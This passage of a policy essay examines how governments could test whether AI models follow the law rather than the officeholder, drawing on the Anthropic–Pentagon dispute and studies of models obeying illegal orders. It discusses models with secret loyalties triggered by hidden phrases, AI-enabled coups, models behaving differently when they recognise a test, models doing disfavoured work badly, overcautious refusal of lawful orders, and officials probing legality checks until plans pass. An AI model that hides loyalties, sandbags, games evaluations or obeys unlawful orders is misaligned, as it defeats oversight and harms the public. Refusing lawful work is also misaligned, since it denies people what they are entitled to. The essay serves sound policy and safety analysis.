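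On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request.

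### The price of declining

Anthropic risked losing much more than the contract, which any supplier that rejects a customer's terms should expect to lose. It estimated that the full measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its total revenue for 2026 by billions of dollars. Lin's injunction prevented most of the loss.

Refusing also had some commercial benefits. The D.C. Circuit noted in April that Anthropic's app had risen to second in the App Store, and that Amodei had told staff the public saw them as heroes. A large company with many private customers can apparently survive this kind of dispute, but a small one that sells mainly to the government might have collapsed in the four weeks before the injunction.

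The pressure on other companies continued after the rulings. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. It is unclear how many suppliers have dropped their own limits or kept quiet about them, since few would have reason to announce it.

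### What a supplier and a dismissed official can recover

Lin's judgment leaves the Pentagon "free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The Pentagon can end its contracts with Anthropic by ordinary lawful means and buy from a company that accepts its terms.

The government has less freedom to drop a supplier for criticising it. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court extended its test for public employees to contractors. Courts weigh a person's speech on public matters against the government's interest in working effectively. Lin thought Anthropic would win under that test too. But when she asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment, the government's lawyer would not give her a clear answer. A more careful administration could cite the contract terms as its reason and not mention the criticism.

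A career official with full legal protection can recover more than Anthropic did. Maurene Comey, the federal prosecutor, won retroactive reinstatement and back pay. Anthropic regained the right to compete for civilian contracts, but no court ordered an agency to buy from it, and the D.C. Circuit saw no way for it to recover lost revenue. Anthropic did get relief faster. Lin blocked most of the measures within four weeks, while Comey waited 15 months for a ruling and John Service waited almost six years to return to the State Department.

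Officials in Schedule Policy/Career are worse off than Comey and, in some respects, than Anthropic. If they think they were fired for political reasons, they must usually complain to the agency that fired them, whereas Anthropic could go directly to independent judges.

Some of these differences are reasonable, because a government must be able to change suppliers and a company can sell to other customers. But the law protects an official who refuses an order only if obeying it would break the law. Anthropic wanted to refuse uses that the Pentagon considered lawful, and neither court held that a supplier can refuse such uses and keep its contract.

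## Testing whether an AI system follows the law or the officeholder

The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over which lawful uses a supplier may refuse. Neither court had to decide whether Claude would refuse an unlawful order, or whether its response would depend on the party of the official who gave it. A test of whether an AI system follows the law would measure both. Researchers have run parts of such a test, and the results varied widely between models. A full version would also need someone to decide which orders are lawful.

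### Orders instead of opinions

Paired-prompt neutrality tests compare how well a model argues for each side of a political question. A test of fidelity to law instead assigns the model a job, gives it an order, and records what it does.

Suppose a model works in a benefits office and can stop payments. An official tells it to send legally required notices to 400 people who failed an eligibility check, then stop their payments. In a second version, the official tells it to skip the notices. If the model carries out the first order and refuses the second, the missing notices are probably the reason, because nothing else changed. To test whether a change of government would affect the model's behavior, the tester repeats both versions with an official from the other party. The model passes if its responses stay the same.

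A model can also get the right answers by accident. One that tends to criticise benefit cuts might refuse the second order for that reason, regardless of the law on notices. The test therefore needs lawful orders that serve policies the model criticises when asked, and unlawful orders that serve policies it praises. For example, a model that calls a deportation policy cruel should still prepare a lawful removal file accurately, and a model that praises school spending should refuse to give schools money that the legislature assigned to something else.

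A model could accept a lawful order and then do the work badly. Incumbents fear the same thing from human officials, and it could be harder to notice in software that handles thousands of files. Graders should therefore compare the quality of the work done for each party as well as count refusals. They should also look at how the model refuses, because declining openly is very different from deleting the file.

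### Law-following AI and the coup report

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that developers design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws, even when the people they work for tell them not to. By agents they mean systems that can do computer-based work as competently as a human expert. They worry about AI "henchmen" that would loyally break the law for the person they serve. Prison and fines don't deter software as they do human henchmen, so developers would build in obedience to the law before anyone uses the agent.

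In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that governments should verify that AI agents will obey the law before giving them public power. An official who wants to do something unlawful usually needs help, and any of the people asked may refuse or tell someone. Replacing those people with AI agents that would obey unlawful orders would remove that protection. The proposal borrows from the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that human agents keep their own duty to follow the law, partly so that employers cannot profit by getting someone else to break it.

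*AI-enabled coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, covers the extreme case, in which leaders use AI to seize power. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, but sufficiently capable AI could do much of those people's work. The report lists three risk factors: an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leaders, secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies the most likely to attempt such a coup, even in an established democracy.

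Giving a model unlawful orders could reveal open loyalty to a leader, because the model would obey them from that leader and refuse them from other people. The test would probably miss a secret loyalty, since someone could train the model to follow the law until it received a particular phrase that the testers didn't know. To find that loyalty, testers would have to examine the training data or the model's internal workings. A test of the model's behaviour would also not address exclusive access, which concerns who may use the system.

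Law-following AI also gives little protection against someone who can change the law first. A president whose party controls the legislature could legalise the persecution of opponents. Unless a constitutional limit still applied, a law-following agent would help carry it out, perhaps more thoroughly than reluctant human officials would.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic tries to keep Claude from helping with lawful abuses of power as well as unlawful ones. Under *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay published by the California Law Review, quotes this passage and notes that the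 rule applies even to requests from Anthropic. Judging legitimacy involves asking whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether others can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. A person could take power lawfully and still fail all of these tests.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, on October 29, 2026. The revision, described in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises the guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. A government agency that builds a service on an OpenAI model is a developer in this scheme, so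 its instructions carry the same authority as any other developer's, regardless of the political rank of the official who gives them.

A model can be faithful to intent and still refuse some orders. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ruled out using the company's models for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic processes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that these red lines are unchanged, and that the description of root-level rules, which no user or developer can override, now puts more emphasis on preventing violations of applicable laws. But OpenAI also warns against a model that privately decides what people really want or "what future society should choose". The model should raise its concerns and leave the decision to people.

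Both companies' models should therefore refuse an official's order to falsify a vote count. They might differ over a validly enacted emergency law that let a president appoint every election official. Claude would have grounds to refuse to help, because the law removes a check on power. To refuse, OpenAI's model would need to find that the request crossed a red line, such as the one on civic participation. Anthropic's approach covers more kinds of abuse but relies more on the model's judgment about contested politics. Both documents describe intended behavior, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

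### Experiments with unlawful and abusive orders

The most direct experiments on official orders concern the laws of war. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* describes a 2025 study in which Mavi and colleagues gave models unlawful targeting orders and treated refusal as a sign of legal alignment.

A high refusal rate doesn't show that a model can tell lawful orders from unlawful ones, since it might refuse anything that mentions an attack. *WARBENCH* (2026) found that refusals were a poor guide to legal compliance across 136 military scenarios. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 percent of them and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1 percent, but Claude did better on legal compliance. No model refused any scenario set in post-Soviet Eurasia, although the violence was as severe as elsewhere, so refusals apparently depended partly on location, which should not have mattered.

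In *The Dictatorship Eval*, the political scientist Andrew Hall tested five models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarians. They included requests from governments or AI companies to build surveillance systems, spread disinformation and find a company's critics. Hall presented the requests at six levels of difficulty, from a plain request to a coding task inside software with an obviously authoritarian purpose. Other AI models scored the answers from 1 to 5, and a score of at least 4 counted as resistance.

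Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent. When Hall spread a request over several messages, Claude and GPT still resisted, while DeepSeek complied every time. But all five models complied with almost all the coding tasks. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for.

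The coding results matter most for government work, where an unlawful programme would probably reach a model as a series of small technical jobs. They are also the hardest to interpret, because a programmer who repairs a database cannot investigate every use of it, and a model that questioned every line of code would be useless. In these tests, however, the surrounding code made the purpose of the work plain.

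According to Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, Anthropic has since used his scenarios to train and test Claude Opus 4.8, under the name "Undermining liberal democracy". This may have made the model safer, but it makes a good score less informative, because the model may have learned little beyond those scenarios. Hall wants future versions of the test to include secret scenarios.

Other experiments place the model in a company. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a chief executive orders an AI agent to help cover up fraud and violent crime. The researchers ran the scenario ten times with each model.

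| Model | Runs in which it followed the illegal order |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 | 0 of 10 |
| OpenAI o3 and GPT-5.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Grok 4 | 5 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 of 10 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 9 of 10 |
| GLM 4.7 | 10 of 10 |

A single scenario can't show how a model treats illegal orders in general, and all the leading developers have since released newer models. But the results vary so widely that an agency choosing between suppliers would have good reason to run its own test.

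That test should vary the rank of the person giving the order. A manager can legitimately waive many company rules, but a minister usually cannot waive a statute. A model that accepts the minister's waiver as readily as the manager's would follow the officeholder over the law.

Models can also defer too much to rules. *Blind Refusal* (2026) found that 18 model configurations refused 75.4 percent of requests for help breaking indefensible rules, including some imposed by an illegitimate authority. Such a model might refuse to break a valid law, but it might also refuse to help someone resist an order with no legal force.

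In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave AI models political requests that differed only in whether they were set in China, a foreign country or a fictional place. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the setting was China. They also resisted requests to organise peaceful support for the government, so they were not simply blocking criticism.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models with 576 requests for help in gaining power or reducing someone else's. The models refused 23.6 percent of requests to take power from another party. The rate was 13.8 percent when an individual would lose power and 41.3 percent when a whole society would. The requests specified no method, lawful or otherwise, so the results don't measure whether models follow the law. Models that refused many of these requests also tended to refuse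 control requests that had nothing to do with power, which is another reason to compare refusals of unlawful orders with refusals of lawful ones.

Martorell and colleagues also swapped the nationalities of the user and the party affected. Averaged over all the models, refusal rates for the American and Chinese sides differed by at most 1.7 percentage points. But the average hid biases in individual models, which they measured using only the requests where the swap changed the result. If *b* requests moved towards refusal and *c* moved away from it, the score is (*b* − *c*)/(*b* + *c*). It runs from −1 to +1, and zero means the changes went both ways equally often. The same calculation would work for political parties, but none of these experiments appears to have compared lawful and unlawful versions of the same official order while also changing the official's party.

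### An invented example with two parties

Suppose a tester gives a model matched orders from officials of party A and party B. The numbers below are invented.

| | Party A's orders | Party B's orders |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful orders refused | 90% | 60% |
| Lawful orders refused | 10% | 2% |
| Gap between unlawful and lawful | 80 points | 58 points |

The model's refusal rate is on average 69 points higher for unlawful orders than for lawful ones, and this gap can serve as its score for fidelity to law. A perfect model would score 100. A model that obeyed every order would score 100 percent on compliance but zero on fidelity to law, because it would refuse neither kind of order. A model that refused every order would also score zero on fidelity.

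The gap between the parties is 19 points, the average of the 30-point difference for unlawful orders and the 8-point difference for lawful ones. If each percentage were based on 100 orders, the margin of error would be about 7 points, so chance would be unlikely to explain the gap.

An agency that saw only the 69 points might think the model was fairly reliable and miss two separate faults. The model carried out 40 percent of party B's unlawful orders, four times the rate for party A, which endangers the public. It also refused party A's lawful orders five times as often as party B's, so party A's voters would get less of the programme they voted for. This is the kind of obstruction that incumbents complain about.

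Testers should publish all four refusal rates, because the averages can also conceal a bias. If the model refused party A's unlawful orders 30 points more often and party B's lawful orders 30 points more often, the party gap would average out to zero. A model could also treat both parties equally and still be unfit for government work, for example if it carried out 40 percent of each party's unlawful orders.

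### Who decides which orders are lawful

The example assumes that the tester already knows which orders are unlawful. This is easy to tell when the order is to falsify votes or ignore a final court judgment. But the legality of many of the most important orders is disputed, and the officials giving them have lawyers who say the orders are lawful.

In the United States, the Trump administration has claimed the authority to settle such disputes within the executive branch. Executive Order 14215, signed on February 18, 2025, makes the legal opinions of the President and the Attorney General "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". Employees may not present a conflicting interpretation as the position of the United States unless the President or the Attorney General authorises it.

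There are good reasons for a rule like this. A government cannot work if each of its two million civilian employees applies a personal reading of the law. Agencies had also long treated Justice Department opinions as binding. The President has a constitutional duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, which requires deciding what they mean. The order does not bind judges, who can still reject the President's interpretation.

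The GSA's contract clause already lets the government test a supplier's model for factors the government chooses, which could include fidelity to law. Executive Order 14215 does not mention software, but it binds federal employees, so those who wrote or marked such a test would have to follow the Attorney General's opinions. They would have to treat any order the Attorney General had approved as lawful and fail a model that refused it. A new Attorney General could reverse the correct answer even if the statutes had not changed. On disputed legal questions, the test would therefore measure obedience to the current officeholders, though it would still measure fidelity to law on settled ones.

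If an AI system in the Justice Department's personnel office had been ordered to process Maurene Comey's dismissal, it should have obeyed under the department's reading of Article II, but refused under Judge Furman's ruling 15 months later. A higher court could change the answer again.

Grading the test only by court rulings would keep officeholders from deciding the right answers, but rulings often come too late. When the first jobs moved into Schedule Policy/Career, a model told to draft a dismissal notice would have had no ruling on the schedule to follow. Courts can also disagree, as they did over the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

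If the developer decided instead, a private company would effectively choose which disputed orders the government could carry out. Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" would then be a serious objection. Hall describes the same difficulty with requests such as "optimize citizen engagement scoring", which might be ordinary administration or the start of a system of repression. A model often has too little context to distinguish the two. Even if its legal reasoning is excellent, any mistake would spread much further than a human official's, because a model used in forty agencies could make the same error in all of them.

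Two existing rules for people suggest a partial solution, since both favour obedience when an order's legality is doubtful and refusal when the order is clearly illegal. Under US military law, a subordinate may presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, as an order to commit a crime would be. The law also protects civil servants who refuse an order that would require them to break the law, but they may lose that protection if they misjudged the law.

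A test could use a similar threshold. Lawyers with different political views, none of whom answered to the incumbents, would classify each order before seeing any model's response. They would count an order as unlawful only if they all agreed that it broke a clear statute or a final judgment, and as lawful only if they all agreed that it was permitted. The remaining orders would be kept separate as contested, and a model would not gain or lose points simply for obeying them.

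When an order's legality is disputed, the test could check whether the model told the official about the dispute, asked which legal opinion supported the order, and kept an accurate record. It could also check whether the model distinguished reversible steps, such as dismissing a prosecutor whom a court could reinstate with back pay, from irreversible ones, such as destroying ballots. The model should take the same precautions with officials of both parties. The test can show whether the model's caution depends on who is in office, but it cannot establish whether the model is right about unsettled law.

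This approach has drawbacks for both sides. If a model raised legal doubts about every important order, an elected government could fairly accuse it of obstruction. But incumbents who relied on new legal theories would usually get their way, because few of their orders would be patently illegal. Dario Amodei's concern about surveillance would also remain, since a use that Congress has never considered may break no law. The panel would protect the test only if the incumbents could not choose its members or replace them after an answer they disliked.

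### Models that recognise tests

Even a well-graded test may not predict how a model behaves in real work, because models can often recognize a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit, Anthropic's graders found signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice. The figures for three other recent Claude models were between 32 and 36 percent.

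Cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction. The direction is crucial for a test of fidelity to law. A model might refuse an obviously staged unlawful order but obey the same order in a real office. It might also notice that a tester had swapped the parties and take more care than usual to treat them alike. Testers can check whether refusal rates change when they make the scenarios more realistic, or when they vary the signs of a test but keep the order the same.

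## Whether the safeguards for officials can work for AI systems

Even a well-designed test of fidelity to law protects the public only if the people who run it want to measure that. In the US government, most of those people work for the incumbents. This is the basis of an argument that checks on the values of AI systems could turn into political tests more easily than checks on officials did:

1. Governments must evaluate the values of the AI systems they rely on.
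2. Whoever controls the evaluation chooses the standard.
3. Incumbents control government purchasing, so suppliers want to meet their standard.
4. A supplier can retrain a model until it passes, and the model cannot resign, sue or testify.
5. A value evaluation can therefore become a test of obedience, and it would meet less resistance than a loyalty board did.

### Whether governments need to test values at all

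Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact" (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman point out in *Conflict of Interest* that offices in every branch use the same few models for research and first drafts. When a staff member asks a model for policy options, the model has to list one first. A slight bias in that order, repeated across thousands of offices, could influence decisions without anyone noticing. David Shive, chief information officer of the General Services Administration, has said that agencies have an "obligation" to "vet" models before using them (FedScoop, *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says*).

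One objection to testing a model's values is that a model is a tool, like a spreadsheet, and should obey an elected government. Voters can punish the official who gives a bad order but not the software that carries it out. On this view, agencies should test models only for accuracy and reliability, which would also keep politics out of purchasing.

But a model, unlike a spreadsheet, may be asked to decide which of 8,000 benefit files look suspicious. It then makes choices that no official specified, and somebody has to check them. Requiring a model to obey every order is also a choice of values, and a test of obedience would reward a model for helping an official break the law. The objection is still a good reason to test models on the work they will do rather than on their opinions about everything.

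### Who chooses the standard

Small decisions by a tester can change a result completely. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* describes a rerun of a Washington Post test for one-sided political answers. With the Post's word limit removed, 16.7 percent of Claude's answers were one-sided. The figure fell to 9.3 percent when the rest of the Post's standing instructions were removed, and to zero when questions the author considered fringe were also dropped. A tester could reasonably defend making or not making each of these changes.

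The person in charge also decides whom to test. Hickok (2026) writes in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that a coalition including her own organisation warned the White House budget office that xAI's Grok was neither objective nor neutral. Its examples included Grok's claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. The administration kept expanding Grok's use. Hickok campaigns for stricter rules, and officials may have had reasons they did not publish, but a neutral standard does little good if nobody applies it to a favoured supplier.

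Defenders of model testing could reply that outsiders can catch this kind of thing. A tester can put the same question to a model a thousand times, change only the party involved, and publish every answer, whereas nobody could rerun Dorothy Bailey's loyalty hearing with different informants. RealClearMarkets' *Let's Prevent 'Woke AI' Through Evidence, Not Edict* (2025) recommends relying on open tests like this instead of government certification, and cites Anthropic's release of its paired-prompt test for others to use.

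This is an advantage over interviews, and probably the best reason to doubt that evaluations of AI values will repeat the history of the loyalty boards. But it depends on outsiders having the questions, the scoring rules and the same model. GSA's contract clause lets the government choose its own benchmarks, and Hickok notes that the public does not know how the "government versions" of commercial models differ from the ordinary ones.

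Another objection is that if the government does not set the standard, unelected companies will. America First Policy Institute's *AI Transparency* argues that developers' hidden design choices already give models political values, and cites a study in which 23 of 24 models leaned left on political orientation tests. Such tests often use multiple-choice questions, which OpenAI considers a narrow way to measure bias. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports a more striking example, in which one widely available model regularly consulted a particular individual's views before answering some sensitive political questions.

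I would not want that individual to set policy for a benefits office, and neither would most voters.

A legislature could write the standard instead of a company or a president, and courts or an outside evaluator could apply it. The institute's own remedy, requiring companies to disclose their design choices, would give incumbents no more control over the answers.

### What competition between suppliers protects

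Several companies sell capable models, and most of their customers are private. A supplier that dislikes the government's standard can therefore refuse it and stay in business, as Anthropic has so far. Bailey had less protection because she could not work for many employers at once.

However, competition encourages variety when customers want different things, and these suppliers are competing for the same customer. Dillingham and colleagues expect that a company will bias its models without being asked if it thinks this will bring faster approval or a better contract. The government also has influence over companies beyond purchasing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* lists chip export licences, antitrust enforcement and the security authorisations that determine which products agencies may buy. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described the administration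 as shaping the industry through case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

Democratic administrations have used such influence too. Biden's officials pressed social media companies to remove posts they considered misinformation, while publicly discussing changes to the companies' legal protections. A federal appeals court found that this pressure was probably unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful.

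There is no public evidence that an American developer has slanted a model to please the current administration, but a source told Axios that companies were joining a voluntary government review of advanced models to stay in the administration's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Competition protects private users well because they can switch models, but it gives much less protection to people whose benefits or tax files an agency processes with a model the agency chose.

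### Retraining instead of dismissal

A loyalty board could remove employees but not change their minds, whereas a supplier can change a model's answers and sell the model to the same agency the next month.

In many cases, retraining a model is better than dismissing an official. If a model treats the parties unequally, retraining fixes the fault and nobody loses a career. The model's supplier can also defend it by suing, and the supplier's engineers can resign or testify.

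A company that supplies AI to the government mainly defends its own business. Anthropic sued after the government publicly excluded it. A company that quietly retrains its model after a private complaint has kept its contract, so it has little to sue over, and perhaps only a few engineers know what changed. By contrast, federal employees under Truman usually knew when a loyalty board had charged them, and some fought their cases for years.

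Employees who learned to give safe answers kept their own judgment and could still use it if given an unlawful order. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, considers an executive who wants to turn a regulatory agency against political opponents. In an agency built around a language model, the executive would need fewer officers to cooperate, and the model could produce plausible justifications for thousands of cases.

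The conclusion therefore holds in a limited form. AI systems will resist screening less than officials did, but outsiders could detect a biased test more easily than a biased hearing, though this depends largely on whether anyone has the right to examine the test.

### Who could invoke each safeguard

Officials gradually won several protections against unfair screening. The table shows who could use the equivalent of each protection for an AI model under US arrangements, and the obstacles to doing so.

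| Safeguard | Who could invoke it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Supplier, Congress, public | Vague terms and undisclosed benchmarks |
| Knowledge of the evidence | Supplier | No clear duty to show it the disputed answers |
| Independent judge | Supplier, in court | Courts review the contract decision, usually not the grading |
| Appeal | Supplier | Retraining is cheaper than a lawsuit |
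| Link to job performance | Supplier, agency user | Users' complaints go to the supplier |
| Expiry | Congress | The executive order has no end date |

Published criteria help only if people can tell what they mean. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), civil rights groups objected that "ideological" could describe free speech and due process as easily as a party platform. They wanted GSA to require compliance with civil rights law instead. That standard would be more stable, because statutes are harder to change than executive orders, but the groups and the administration disagree about what civil rights law requires. The privacy organisation EPIC and its allies later complained that GSA had also not explained how to measure "objectivity".

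In another programme, the administration decided not to publish even its framework for evaluating advanced models, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Companies saw the final version at a meeting but could not scan or photograph it (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). The framework's tests concern cyberattacks, and there are good reasons to classify questions that could help attackers, but those reasons do not apply to questions about tax policy.

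William Greene lost his clearance without knowing the evidence against him. Knowing the evidence would help an AI supplier even more than it would have helped Greene. He could have questioned an informant's memory, but a supplier that receives the prompt and the answer can run the prompt again and find out whether the fault is real. Without them it can do very little. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, describes a dispute over whether an Anthropic model was too dangerous to sell, in which the company said the government had shown almost none of its evidence.

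An independent judge has become harder to create within the executive branch. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 precedent that let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal by the President. A new AI commission with executive powers would therefore probably answer to the President. An independent judge would have to come from the courts, Congress or outside government.

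Appeals are mainly for suppliers. An agency employee who notices that a model treats the parties differently can report it through the channel that the budget office requires, but Hickok points out that the report usually goes to the vendor, which has an obvious conflict of interest. Members of the public may be able to contest a decision about their own benefits, but they generally cannot contest the test that the model passed. State contracts give them little more protection. In contracts from California, Florida and Utah, 5.3 percent of provisions dealt with transparency and 2.4 percent with fairness and accountability (Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use*, 2026).

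The court in *Norton v. Macy* required a link to job performance, and that requirement transfers well to AI systems. An agency would have to explain why a model's answers about abortion matter to its job of sorting invoices. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each system's purpose, tests and versions, and that courts defer to agencies that have audited their systems properly. People affected by a decision could then challenge the testing behind it. But the agency would write its own dossier, and someone would still have to set the audit standard.

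Expiry matters more for models than for people, because a supplier can replace a model several times a year. Caputo would require a new legal process when an update effectively changes the rule a system applies. Even without an update, a model's politics may shift as it works. *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* reports that AI agents given grinding, thankless tasks tended to adopt a disaffected persona. A pass or fail from last year may therefore be a poor guide to a model's behaviour now.

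### Published questions and secret questions

If a tester publishes its questions, suppliers can train their models to answer those questions and little else, but if it keeps them secret, a supplier cannot show that they were unfair. Both problems are already visible in Anthropic's use of Andrew Hall's dictatorship scenarios for training and in GSA's right to use undisclosed benchmarks.

Peterson adds that officials can learn a test as well. Suppose an agency uses an AI system to check whether proposed actions are lawful. An official who wants to investigate the government's critics submits the plan, sees it flagged, and rewords it as a routine audit of "high-risk" organisations. After enough attempts, the official knows what passes. In Peterson's mathematical model, making such checks more standardised and easier to audit at first deters open violations, but beyond a certain point it can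 increase the danger, because a later government inherits reliable knowledge of what the checks will allow. This result is theoretical, and no data support it yet. Peterson does not recommend abandoning standard checks, but wants outsiders to see more and insiders to have fewer chances to probe.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the scoring rules and the types of question in advance, keep the actual questions secret until the test is over, and then release them with the model's answers. Suppliers could contest the result, and the tester would write new questions for the next round.

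The old questions would remain useful for checking whether a supplier had trained on them. If a model treated both parties alike in 98 percent of 400 published pairs but in only 83 percent of 400 new ones, the gap would be too large to be chance. Either the supplier trained on the published pairs or the new pairs are harder. Testing an older model, trained before any of the pairs were public, on both sets would help show which explanation is right.

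This compromise costs money because good questions take a long time to write, and a supplier could still lose sales before it saw the evidence. If the person in charge of the secret questions works for the incumbents, they could also choose questions that a disliked supplier is likely to fail. Depositing the questions with an outside body before the test would at least stop officials from changing them after seeing the answers.

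### Proposals for outside evaluators

Dillingham and colleagues come closest to proposing what the argument calls for. They want Congress to set up a technical team to test whether the models used in government are loyal to the law and the Constitution over anyone in the executive branch. The team could sit in an existing congressional agency or a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which once advised Congress on technology. The Foundation for American Innovation's version suggests placing it in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

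Such a team would not depend on the President for its jobs, but it would depend on Congress, which the President's party may control. It would also need access that companies and agencies might resist giving. Dillingham and colleagues cite an experiment in which auditors found a model's hidden goal only when they had its weights and training data. As an interim step, they suggest that independent researchers start testing commercial models now, but these researchers would usually lack that access. They could still catch open political bias, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *AI Integrity* describes as relatively easy to detect.

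Other proposals rely on private auditors. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the proposed FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed "independent verification organizations". But a Commerce Department appointee would license these auditors. They would assess catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures at least 50 people, not political values. GAO would report on the auditors' independence from the AI industry, but not from the administration.

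The bill's rules for emergency orders are a better template for value evaluations than its rules for auditors. To restrict a dangerous model, the Secretary of Commerce would have to state the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government had to justify the order, and could then go to court. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Congress could give suppliers similar rights when an agency suspends a model for bias.

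Under a White House plan, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have made a voluntary commitment to hire external safety auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The government task force behind the plan includes Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic, and Scott Kupor, who runs the personnel agency behind Schedule Policy/Career. The audits are about safety, and the same arrangement would not be independent enough for auditing political values. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai, whose company sells AI assessments, asks who will audit the auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, so that companies no longer choose their own evaluators. Whoever appointed that body's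 board would have considerable influence over the results.

Cross-party panels would deal with partisanship more directly. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all seemed to prefer less slanted answers, and argues for giving ordinary Americans a say in when models should be neutral. If a bad mark required agreement between raters from both parties, neither party could fail a supplier alone. But while raters can judge whether an essay sounds fair, they are not qualified to judge whether an order is lawful, and raters from both parties could share a prejudice against a small movement.

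All these proposals also need tests that work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a blueprint for federal AI rules, warned that its audits and purchasing requirements relied on methods that do not yet exist. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend are still notoriously difficult to build. According to the same organisation's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An audit of government AI could fail in the same way if it covered a model's essays about politics but not the files it processes.
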